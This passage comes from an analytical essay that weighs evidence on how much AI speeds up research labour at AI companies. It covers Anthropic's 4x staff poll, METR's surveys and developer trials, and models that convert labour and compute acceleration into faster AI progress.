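But the condition covers only projects, and people can take on extra tasks within a project. The researcher who uses AI to make five charts for her paper instead of one would have written the paper anyway, so she might count all five. METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, which would make their answers too high. The condition also appeared only in the example, so someone answering quickly could easily miss it.

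A 4x gain on core projects can also mean a much smaller gain for the whole job. Suppose core projects took up 60% of a researcher's week before AI, and AI makes her four times as fast at them but doesn't help with the rest. By Amdahl's law, her overall speedup is 1 / (0.4 + 0.15), or 1.8x. This could explain part of the gap between the poll and Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x. He believes Anthropic staff who have thought about the question in some detail would estimate the company's serial labour acceleration to be closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

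The poll also asked about an early version of a new model. In a comment on Redwood Research's post, one of Greenblatt's readers observed that people who have just received a major new model tend to think of the tasks it sped up enormously, and haven't yet noticed which tasks now hold them up.

In the first weeks of internal use at Anthropic, several people said that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic followed up only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that staff underrated.

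In the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic called the poll somewhat useful for tracking change over time but said it was highly uncertain about the 4x figure. By June, it expected the true uplift in March to have been "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still considered it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

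### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked about speed and value separately because it suspected that people usually think about speed when asked about productivity. The median answer for speed was 3x. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

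Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. They also estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of last month's value they would have delivered in one month without AI. Someone who would have needed two months should put the fraction at about half. She should put the number of copies at at least two, and probably more, since two people who have to coordinate usually achieve less than one person with twice the time.

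The answers didn't fit together this way. The month and fraction questions gave noticeably different results, although METR had designed them to be equivalent, and the number of copies wasn't clearly higher than the number of months. A company that asked only one of these questions could have reported a typical gain of 40% or 100%, depending on which it picked.

People also had trouble describing how they actually work. About two thirds of respondents triggered at least one of METR's warnings about data quality. By far the most common problem was that their shares of working time added up to 150% or more. Imagining a month of work without AI is surely harder than dividing up the time they actually worked. METR still considers the answers broadly consistent. It removed only ten people, and most of its main results don't depend on how strictly it filters, though the median for speed can change.

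METR recruited its respondents from GitHub, university and conference directories, X, its own staff and their professional contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among staff and their contacts. Roughly 70% of respondents were paid, $200 on average. People with strong views on AI may have been more willing to complete a long survey, and respondents who used AI more reported higher value gains.

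METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They may have lowered their answers because METR's earlier trial found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. They may also have lowered them too far, or AI may help less with the work they do. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that explanation is right, the other groups' answers are too high.

Estimated time savings can be much larger than the value people think they get from AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covered 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x on tasks done with Claude Code.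 METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and considers the true productivity multiplier substantially lower, because the transcripts leave out work that staff did without Claude Code and include tasks that nobody would have done by hand.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who had answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. Another person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity instead of value. It had too little information to judge the other two. METR therefore couldn't confirm any of the seven people's answers, but it checked only the most extreme answers, where one would expect the most errors.

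METR tried to check the reported multipliers by asking how much salary people would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29%. METR calls this weak evidence, though it seems compatible with a large gain, because an AI model estimated the salaries, the answers varied enormously, and some people would supposedly give up more than they earn. Employers also receive most of the benefit when an employee produces more. METR suggests actually removing some people's AI access for a month, and asking employers what they would pay to prevent it.

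### The early-2025 trial

Much of the distrust of self-reports comes from a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (METR, 2026), with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer.

The slowdown itself is out of date, because the developers used AI tools from early 2025 and METR believes that developers were getting more help from AI by early 2026. The trial is still useful because METR could compare how fast people thought they were with how fast they were. METR puts the developers' perceived gain at about 32%, equivalent to thinking AI cut the time per task by about 24%. That estimate was off by more than 40 percentage points. Extra tasks can't explain much of this error, because the developers didn't seem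 to change what they worked on when they had AI.

There are two obvious ways to correct the 4x by the same amount, and they give different results. The developers thought they were 1.32 times as fast but were really 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.57. Dividing 4x by this factor gives 2.5x. Alternatively, a 4x speedup means that tasks take 75% less time, and subtracting the developers' error of 43 percentage points leaves 32% less time, which is a speedup of 1.5x. One of Greenblatt's readers also corrected the 4x for this error and got up to 1.5x.

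| What staff estimate | Corrected by a factor of 1.57 | Corrected by 43 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.9x | 1.3x |
| 4x | 2.5x | 1.5x |
| 12x | 7.6x | 1.9x |

The right-hand column can't be right for very large speedups. Even if AI cut the time to zero and staff reported this accurately, the correction would make them only 2.3 times as fast. The middle column is more reasonable, but it assumes that people who are several times as fast misjudge their speed by the same factor as people whom AI slowed down. That factor also comes from just sixteen people. If the true slowdown was at either end of METR's interval, a reported 4x would be corrected to 3x or 2.2x.

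Surveys have tended to show larger gains from AI than experiments have. Improvements in AI probably explain some of the difference, since most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later. METR's own early-2025 trial is the only study it knows of that measured both perceived and actual gains for the same people.

METR's 2026 respondents also estimated their gain for March 2025, the middle of the trial. Their median was 1.3x, almost the same as the speedup the trial's developers believed they had. The respondents were different people doing partly different work, so AI may actually have helped them. But nothing in their answers suggests that they judge AI's help better than the sixteen developers did.

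### The late-2025 follow-up

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR again let them choose tasks from their own projects and randomly decided which tasks they could use AI on.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | As a speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
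| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both later intervals are consistent with no change, and they overlap too much to tell whether returning developers gained more than new ones. METR considers the results unreliable evidence of AI's effect and thinks they probably understate it, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

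More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, so METR's trial missed some of the people who expect the most from AI. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One developer avoided any task that would take him 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2. Suppose he has three such tasks, and seven others that take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI. If he submits only the seven, METR measures a 10% time saving, a speedup of about 1.1x. All ten tasks would take him 74 hours by hand and 18.6 hours with AI, a speedup of about 4x.

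The trial's result and a self-report of 4x could both be accurate for this developer. METR thinks its selection problems affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But in this example, leaving out three tasks out of ten is enough to hide most of the speedup. On the other hand, the 20-hour tasks may be Cadillac tasks that he would never have done by hand. If so, leaving them out brings the trial's result closer to the uplift on old tasks.

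Some developers also failed to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none. If they tended to give up on the longest tasks, the finished tasks would make work without AI look faster than it is.

Task times also became harder to record, because developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and some found it difficult to say how long each task had taken. If they counted an agent's running time as their own, the trial would understate their speedup, and the error could grow with the number of agents.

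Differences in quality could have biased the results either way. Some developers said their code, documentation or tests differed depending on whether they used AI. If they wrote more tests with AI, the times understate its benefit, and if they accepted worse code, the times overstate it.

METR has considered running shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also have each developer use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers could then no longer withhold individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and METR would find it harder to detect an effect. Trials like these are also likely to become more expensive as AI improves, because somebody still has to do the work without AI. At $50 an hour, a 20-hour task costs $1,000.

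### Which way the errors point

Selection probably biases survey results upward and trial results downward, because people who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely to answer a voluntary poll about a new model and less likely to join a trial that takes AI away from them. The true speedup for a typical developer in late 2025 may therefore lie above METR's 1.04x to 1.22x and below what enthusiasts reported. These trials can't set a lower limit on the speedup for Anthropic's researchers in March 2026, who did different work with a stronger model.

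Extra tasks also inflate estimates of speed. In METR's survey, the medians were 3x for speed and at most 2x for value. METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger, because it had expected more Cadillac tasks, such as academics using AI to make small websites. Such tasks may be rarer than METR thought, or some respondents may still have been thinking about speed when they answered the questions about value.

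Some errors make the poll's 4x too low. Anthropic asked only about projects that would have gone ahead anyway, which excluded any valuable projects that AI made possible. Its staff may also have reasons to understate what AI can do. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's February report, discusses a different survey. Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and told them at the start that their answers were a main input in deciding whether a stricter level of safeguards applied. Five of them initially gave answers that suggested more risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant.

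METR thought the framing and the follow-up could both have made the model look less capable, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. The poll behind the 4x was more casual, and Anthropic hasn't described any follow-ups to it. But staff who know that a high multiplier could trigger safety commitments might still hesitate to report one, and staff proud of their model might exaggerate.

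Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has given a much lower estimate than his staff. Comments on Redwood Research's post quote him as saying in February 2026 that coding models gave "maybe" a 15–20% "total factor speed up". They also quote a survey of 16 staff about Opus 4.6, released that month, whose estimates ranged from 1.3x to 8x with a median of 2x. Amodei seems to have meant the effect on the company's overall progress, which also depends on compute, so he and his staff may not disagree. But a reader who took the staff's "productivity uplift" as the speedup in AI progress would greatly overestimate it.

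The 4x figure for March 2026 probably overstates how much more valuable people's work became, because the errors that inflate it look larger than those that deflate it. Misjudged time could account for a factor of 1.57 if the developers of early 2025 were typical, and allowing for extra charts or tests within a project would lower the figure further. The workers in METR's survey put their value uplift at 1.4x to 2x. Anthropic's staff plausibly gained more, since they had a model that the company hadn't released to the public. A value uplift between 1.5x and 2.5x fits this evidence better than 4x. That range is a judgement, and a careful survey inside the company could move it in either direction.

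METR and Greenblatt disagree about whom to ask in such a survey. METR recommends managers or people who study productivity for the company, because they are closer to the decisions about how much AI is worth paying for. Greenblatt would rather ask staff who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means and are interested in AI forecasting, even if they aren't a representative sample. Both proposals would exclude most of the people who answered the Slack poll. They could also introduce a new bias, because people who know the research on overestimation may correct for it too strongly, as METR's staff may have done.

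Repeating the same poll seems to avoid much of the problem. If staff always overestimate by the same factor, that factor cancels out when two polls are compared, but the polls have to match. One of Greenblatt's readers divided the 4x by the 2.5x average from the survey of 16 people and concluded that Mythos Preview was 59% better than Opus 4.6. But the 4x is a geometric mean, while the 2.5x is an ordinary average, which a single answer of 8x would have raised considerably.

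Anthropic's staff reported a 12x multiplier in the autumn, three times the March figure. Their productivity tripled only if the error in these reports stayed the same, and it may well have grown. People probably take on more extra tasks as AI gets faster, and their memory of working without it fades. One employee whom Anthropic quoted in June had last written code by hand about five months earlier.

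## Why is faster staff worth more than more staff?

Even if Anthropic's staff had judged their 4x correctly, forecasters would still need to know whether it was equivalent to faster staff or more staff. Having every researcher work four times as fast (a 4x serial labour acceleration) would speed up research much more than having four times as many researchers (a 4x parallel labour acceleration).

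Suppose a project takes one researcher 10 weeks. For 4 of those weeks, each step depends on the result of the step before. Several people could divide up the other 6 weeks of work. A researcher who is four times as fast finishes the project in 2.5 weeks. Four researchers at normal speed need 4 weeks for the dependent steps and 1.5 weeks for the rest, or 5.5 weeks in total. Adding more researchers at normal speed can't bring the total below 4 weeks.

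The four could instead take one project each and finish all four in 10 weeks, the same time the fast researcher would need. But she has her first result after 2.5 weeks and can use it to choose her second project, whereas the four have to choose all their projects before anyone has a result.

Additional researchers may also duplicate each other's work. Say there are ten promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. Four researchers will try 3.4 different ideas on average and forty will try 9.9, so ten times the staff covers less than three times as many ideas. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why this matters more in research than in manufacturing. A factory that makes the same robot twice has two robots, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have only one algorithm. Forethought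 calls the diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel the "stepping on toes effect".

Researchers can avoid duplicating work by coordinating, but coordination takes more time as the team grows. A team of 4 has 6 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of 16 has 120.

### Converting staff into speed

Forecasters usually convert a parallel acceleration into a serial one by raising it to a power below one:

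serial acceleration = (parallel acceleration)^λ

If λ were 1, doubling the staff would be as good as doubling their speed, and if it were 0, extra staff would add nothing. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), built by a group of forecasters to predict when AI will automate its own development, uses a λ of about 0.5. At that value, a company would need four times the staff to match a doubling of speed, and sixteen times the staff to match a fourfold speedup. The group says only some of the model's values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

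λ may also fall as a company grows. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use roughly 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000.

| λ | Speedup that 4x the staff is worth | Staff needed to match a 4x speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 7.2x |
| 0.5 | 2x | 16x |
| 0.3 | 1.5x | about 100x |

Trammell doubts that a formula of this kind holds for very large numbers of researchers. Under the formula, with a λ of 0.5, a million times the staff would give a thousandfold speedup, and hiring more people would always add more speed. He argues that only so many researchers can work usefully at once, and that this limit rises only as people find better ways to divide up research and combine the results. To find the limit for AI agents, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of them the same well-defined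 problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. He says hardly anyone has studied the question.

If λ is 0.5 and someone would need two months without AI to do what she does in one month with it, replacing her should take four copies of her working without AI. In METR's survey, however, there was no clear difference between the number of months people gave and the number of copies.

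### The slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland (a forecaster at the AI Futures Project) compare two imaginary AI companies. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company and has 4,000 researchers and engineers working for a year. SlowCorp has only 800, none better than the median at a leading company, and they have only a week. Both companies have the same total compute, so SlowCorp can use a year's worth in its week. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match all of SlowCorp's progress on algorithms.

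AutomatedCorp also has the same total compute, but with 200,000 world-class researchers and engineers working for 50 years. It represents a company whose AI researchers are as good as the best people and 50 times as fast. Greenblatt argues that if losing so much labour would set SlowCorp back badly, then gaining a similar amount should help AutomatedCorp a lot. He expects it to make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Conversely, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little from AutomatedCorp.

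The two gaps are similar in size only because of how Greenblatt and Lifland discount headcount. NormalCorp has 5 times SlowCorp's staff and AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's, but at the values of λ Greenblatt and Lifland use, both differences are worth about a threefold speedup. Each company also has 50 times the serial time of the one below it. Before allowing for ability, its labour is therefore worth roughly 150 to 160 times as much, mostly because of speed.

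Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why gaining labour might help less than losing it hurts. People need time to get started and to switch between tasks, so they may get much less than a fiftieth of a year's work done in a week. Giving SlowCorp two weeks instead of one could allow for this. A few excellent researchers may also matter more than the rest, and SlowCorp loses them, while AutomatedCorp only gains more of them.

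Another reason is that companies may already have a sensible balance between staff and compute. A wheat farmer would lose most of the crop with a hundredth of the usual water, but would gain little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this makes a big difference, because the compute used in AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold in roughly the twelve years before they wrote. But researchers had those years to adapt their methods, whereas SlowCorp has to start immediately with methods that suit a much faster company. It would probably do worse than a company that had always been slow, so its difficulties may lead us to overestimate how much AutomatedCorp would gain.

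In reply to such doubts, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who have as much compute as we do but think 50 times more slowly. To them, NormalCorp would look much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. If SlowCorp really would do badly, the aliens would be wrong to conclude that extra speed hardly helps. We would need a specific reason to think the benefits of speed run out just above human speed. This is a good argument against treating human speed as special, but it doesn't support any particular number, and both the 10x and the 20x are guesses. The thought experiment is also about AI that can replace researchers entirely, which today's agents can't do.

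### What kind of labour do agents provide?

Using AI agents is partly like having more staff, because a company can run thousands of copies, and partly like having faster staff, because each copy does some tasks much faster than a person. But people still have to direct the agents and check their work, and they do that at human speed. Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI makes people 3 to 10 times faster at many engineering and research tasks, but speeds up others much less. By contrast, someone with a serial acceleration of 4x would do all of her tasks four times as fast, including deciding what to work on.

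Adding agents may not reduce the time people spend directing the work. Liang (2026) models a task as many small decisions, some of them too novel for an agent to make without human judgement. In this model, better agents reduce the human effort a task requires, but a task twice as large still requires twice as much of it. The result follows from Liang's assumptions rather than from measurement, but it fits the experience of companies whose agents produce more code than people can review.

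Agents could be better or worse than people at working in parallel. Trammell points out that copies of one model share much the same biases. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. In the example with ten ideas, forty copies might all pick the same one. But copies can also start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs, so they don't need the months of training that a new employee might. As of April 2026, Greenblatt thought agents were bad at delegating to other agents. Their instructions were too specific or left out context that the other agent lacked. Adding a person helped substantially, even one who knew little about the project.

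The number of agents therefore doesn't determine either the parallel or the serial acceleration. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 30,000 agents. If each agent were as good as another researcher, the company would have 31 times the staff. Its parallel acceleration would be 31x and, at a λ of 0.5, its serial acceleration would be 5.6x. But the extra people in the parallel test can do the whole job and already know the company. If it takes five agents to add as much as one such colleague, the parallel acceleration is 7x and the serial acceleration is 2.6x. If it takes thirty, they are 2x and 1.4x.

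When AI takes over a share of a researcher's tasks, her speedup depends on how much of her time those tasks used to take. Suppose AI does half of her tasks and she no longer spends any time on them. If they used to take half her time, she is now twice as fast, which is worth 2.7 times the staff if λ is 0.7 and 10 times the staff if λ is 0.3. If they took a tenth of her time, she is 1.1 times as fast, which is worth 1.2 to 1.4 times the staff for the same values of λ.

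### Estimates of serial labour acceleration

In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimated the serial speedup in research engineering at about 1.4x at the start of 2026 and 1.6x at OpenAI and Anthropic by the beginning of April. Engineering here includes coding, meetings and deciding what to build. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he raised his engineering estimate for the company to about 1.75x, alongside the estimate of 1.55x for all of its research labour in Redwood Research's post. He had low confidence in both estimates.

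Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's serial acceleration was as high as the 4x in its poll. He suspects that people asked about AI's help think of how much longer their current work would take without it. He guesses that their answer might be 3x to 20x at a company where the serial acceleration is 1.6x. The poll's 4x is within that range, so it could be compatible with his estimate if staff were answering that question rather than estimating serial acceleration.

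Later estimates are somewhat higher. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for AI R&D labour as a whole. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated 2x for coding alone. The group's post calls Kokotajlo's figure a speedup, but its model measures coding uplift as an equivalent increase in the number of engineers. If Kokotajlo meant twice as many engineers, his 2x is equivalent to a 1.4x speedup at a λ of 0.5.

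These estimates aren't independent. Kokotajlo based his partly on Greenblatt's 1.7x and partly on Anthropic's 4x. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives Greenblatt's figure as about 1.6x and says the AI Futures team told him theirs was similar. The agreement among the estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had been made separately.

Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x for Anthropic's researchers is higher and relies on different evidence, the eightfold rise in merged code. The estimate depends little on how well extra code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), researchers spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made them 23 times as fast at it for merged code to rise eightfold. If code is a good replacement (an elasticity of 2), they spend most of their time coding, and a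 speedup of 4.8x is enough. Before any correction for the value of the code, Kwa's model gives a serial acceleration of about 2.8x in the first case and 2.9x in the second.

The value of the new code matters much more. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, thinks that AI may use 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and that about half of the code may have very little value. He estimates that researchers would then produce closer to 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's basic formula takes the square root of the increase in code, which gives 1.6x, almost the same as Greenblatt's estimate. Kwa doubts that longer code explains so much of the rise, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025 and he has heard that the newer models aren't much wordier. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at that point, then rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and later to 8 times.

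All of these estimates predate the stronger internal models that Anthropic's staff were using by the autumn.

### Faster staff would do different work

One reader of Redwood Research's post called even serial labour acceleration "still not ideal". Staff who work faster but have no AI still have to write all their code by hand, so they would write less code than ordinary staff with AI and do more other work. To choose a value for X, a company has to compare two different sets of results.

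Suppose a team without AI produces 10 analyses and 10 programs a month, all of which take the same time and are worth the same. With AI, it produces 10 analyses and 30 programs. If the extra 20 programs are each worth half as much as an analysis, the month's work is worth 30 analyses. The team could match that without AI by working 1.5 times as fast and producing 20 analyses and 10 programs, so X is 1.5. If the extra programs are worth as much as the first 10, X is 2. Two managers who agree on what the team produced and how long it took could therefore disagree about X because they value the extra programs differently.

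The indifference test, however, counts extra work only at its value to the company, while a time comparison counts it in full. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long 41 engineers would have needed without AI to write the code they added to OpenAI's public Codex project. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate exceeded 24 hours of work on 8% of the days on which an engineer contributed, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would "build less or build differently". The indifference test accounts for that choice and for drawbacks that a time comparison misses, such as code that nobody understands well.

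But no company can run this test, because none can make its staff 1.5 times as fast and see whether it is worse off without AI. The comparison is especially hard for work that staff lack the skills to do without AI. Greenblatt thinks people are taking on more of this work, which they couldn't do by hand at any speed without first learning how.

The company also has to decide which uses of AI it would give up. AI companies use existing models to generate training material for new ones and grade their answers, in quantities that people couldn't match even at several times their normal speed. If the company gave up these uses too, X could be very high even if AI hardly helped staff with their own work. If it kept them, X could be low even though these uses sped up AI progress, and a forecaster would have to estimate their effect separately.

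## How much faster does research go when its labour goes faster?

Faster staff still have to wait for their experiments to run, so research speeds up by less than labour does. In an appendix to Redwood Research's post about the 4x poll, Greenblatt estimates by how much with two formulas:

AI R&D speedup = (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

AI progress speedup = 2/3 × AI R&D speedup + 1/3

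Labour and experiment compute are measured relative to what the company would have had without AI's help, so each factor is 1 if AI changes nothing. The exponents add to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that staff who are X times as fast, with X times the experiment compute, would do research X times as fast. The second formula uses 2/3 and 1/3 because he guesses that 2/3 of progress comes from better methods and 1/3 from larger training runs.

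With the same compute, a fourfold serial labour acceleration makes research about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55) and AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. To double AI progress, research must be 2.5 times as fast (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2), which requires a labour acceleration of about 5.3x. Quadrupling the number of staff, with a λ of 0.5, would make AI progress only 1.3 times as fast.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and also finds a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table includes his estimate of 1.55x for Anthropic in April 2026.

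| Labour exponent | AI progress from 1.55x labour | AI progress from 4x labour | Labour acceleration needed for 2x progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09x | 1.34x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.18x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 1.24x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

At 1.55x, the choice of exponent hardly matters, because AI progress speeds up by less than a quarter in every row. The choice matters much more for predicting when progress will double.

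The formulas give the speed of research at one moment. They don't account for how discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easier ones, so a company that is 2.15 times as fast today might not make 2.15 years' worth of discoveries in a year. Greenblatt also expects the first formula to hold only while labour and compute grow less than about 30-fold.

### Checking the constants

Greenblatt's constants are judgements, but companies' spending provides a rough check on the labour exponent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company getting the most research for its money spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models.

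Spending more on salaries adds people but doesn't make them faster, so that third isn't directly comparable with 0.55. Suppose the exponent on labour speed is 0.5 and λ is also 0.5. Headcount then has an exponent of 0.25 and compute has one of 0.5, so the company should spend a third of its budget on staff, which matches the estimate. As λ rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the labour-speed exponent that gives a one-third share falls from about 0.6 to about 0.4. Greenblatt's 0.55 falls within this range, and 0.3 looks too low. The check depends on the companies' judgement about what to buy, and it uses figures from before agents did much of the work.

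Two thirds looks high for algorithms' share of progress. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, training compute has grown 4–5x a year since 2010. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by 3x a year, counting only the first and largest stage of training, or by up to 10x a year for the whole process. If doubling the efficiency of algorithms helps as much as doubling the compute, algorithms account for 42% of progress at 3x a year and 60% at 10x.

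If the share is 42%, making labour four times as fast makes AI progress only 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress requires labour to be about nine times as fast. There is little data on training compute since 2024, so Greenblatt's figure of two thirds could still be right for recent models.

It may also be wrong to treat the two parts as separate. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly in large training runs. If future improvements are similar, a company that discovers them twice as fast will have to wait for more chips before it gets the full benefit.

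### When more labour stops helping

In Greenblatt's first formula, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, doubling the staff's speed makes research 1.46 times as fast, however fast they already are. He thinks real research is closer to this than to the main alternative, in which the speedup from extra labour soon reaches a limit.

Both are cases of the *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function. Its elasticity, σ, is the measure that Demirer and colleagues estimated for code and human effort, applied here to compute and labour. It is 0 if every experiment needs a fixed amount of thought per hour of chip time, and higher if researchers can think harder and run only the three most promising experiments out of ten. With Greenblatt's weights, the function is:

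AI R&D speedup = (0.55 × labour^r + 0.45 × compute^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The formula for r breaks down at σ = 1, but the function approaches Greenblatt's as σ approaches 1. At σ = 0.5, r is −1, and with compute unchanged the function becomes 1 / (0.55/labour + 0.45). Making labour four times as fast then makes research 1.7 times as fast. Infinitely fast labour would make research 2.2 times as fast, because the first term would disappear and leave 1/0.45.

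| σ | AI R&D speedup from 4x labour | AI progress speedup from 4x labour | Highest possible AI progress speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.7x | 1.5x | 1.8x |
| 1 (Greenblatt) | 2.15x | 1.75x | no limit |
| 2.58 | 2.5x | 2x | no limit |

So if σ is 0.5, faster labour alone can never double AI progress, even if AI takes over all the thinking.

Bottlenecks can also arise between research tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models research as many tasks that can't easily replace each other, some done by people and some by machines (AI and other equipment). If machines account for 20% of research spending, making them 1% more productive speeds up progress by about 0.2%. The machines' share of spending can't exceed the share of tasks they do, and it falls as they improve, because people's tasks increasingly limit progress. So in this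 model, making AI much better at tasks it already does can speed up research less than having it take over new ones.

### Two estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to salaries over those years, so if compute and labour can easily replace each other, the companies should have bought much more compute per employee. A 1% rise in salaries relative to the price of compute should raise compute per employee by σ%.

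Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and labour easy to substitute for each other. But by 2024, a researcher also needed far more compute to test an idea on a model of current size. They therefore made a second estimate, using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models instead of the amount of compute, and got −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

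With Greenblatt's weights, making labour four times faster would double the pace of AI progress under the first estimate and leave it unchanged under the second. Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The data are too poor to choose between the estimates. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu estimated many of the salaries from job postings and similar sources. Their only source on research compute was a press report about OpenAI in 2024, which put research compute at a third of training compute. They applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 R&D compute on experiments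 and 10% on final training runs, though the two sources may define research compute differently. An error in the ratio wouldn't bias the results if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

History gives some reason to doubt a very low σ. Experiment compute has grown far more than research staff since about 2012. If labour and raw compute were poor substitutes, companies should now have more chips than their researchers can use and should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, but they keep buying more. This argument is much weaker if research depends on the number of large experiments rather than raw compute, because models have grown along with compute.

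Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give some teams extra researchers and others extra compute, then compare the results. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Models of the feedback from AI to AI research don't always address the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that limited compute for experiments could slow progress but leaves this constraint out of its model.

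### What researchers said about compute

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers considered a scenario in which a company replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, giving it 900 times the labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough extra compute to run the copies.

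Most of the researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so a lot more labour wouldn't produce an enormous speedup. The researchers still estimated that AI progress would go 2 to 20 times as fast, because better researchers could get more out of the same chips, for example by stopping failing experiments early or avoiding subtle mistakes that make a result useless.

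The researchers expected larger gains for small experiments, which are often limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code. But small experiments can't always replace large ones. One researcher pointed out that training with human feedback, which works on large language models, might not have improved early ones such as GPT-2. A company that tested the method only on small models could have rejected it.

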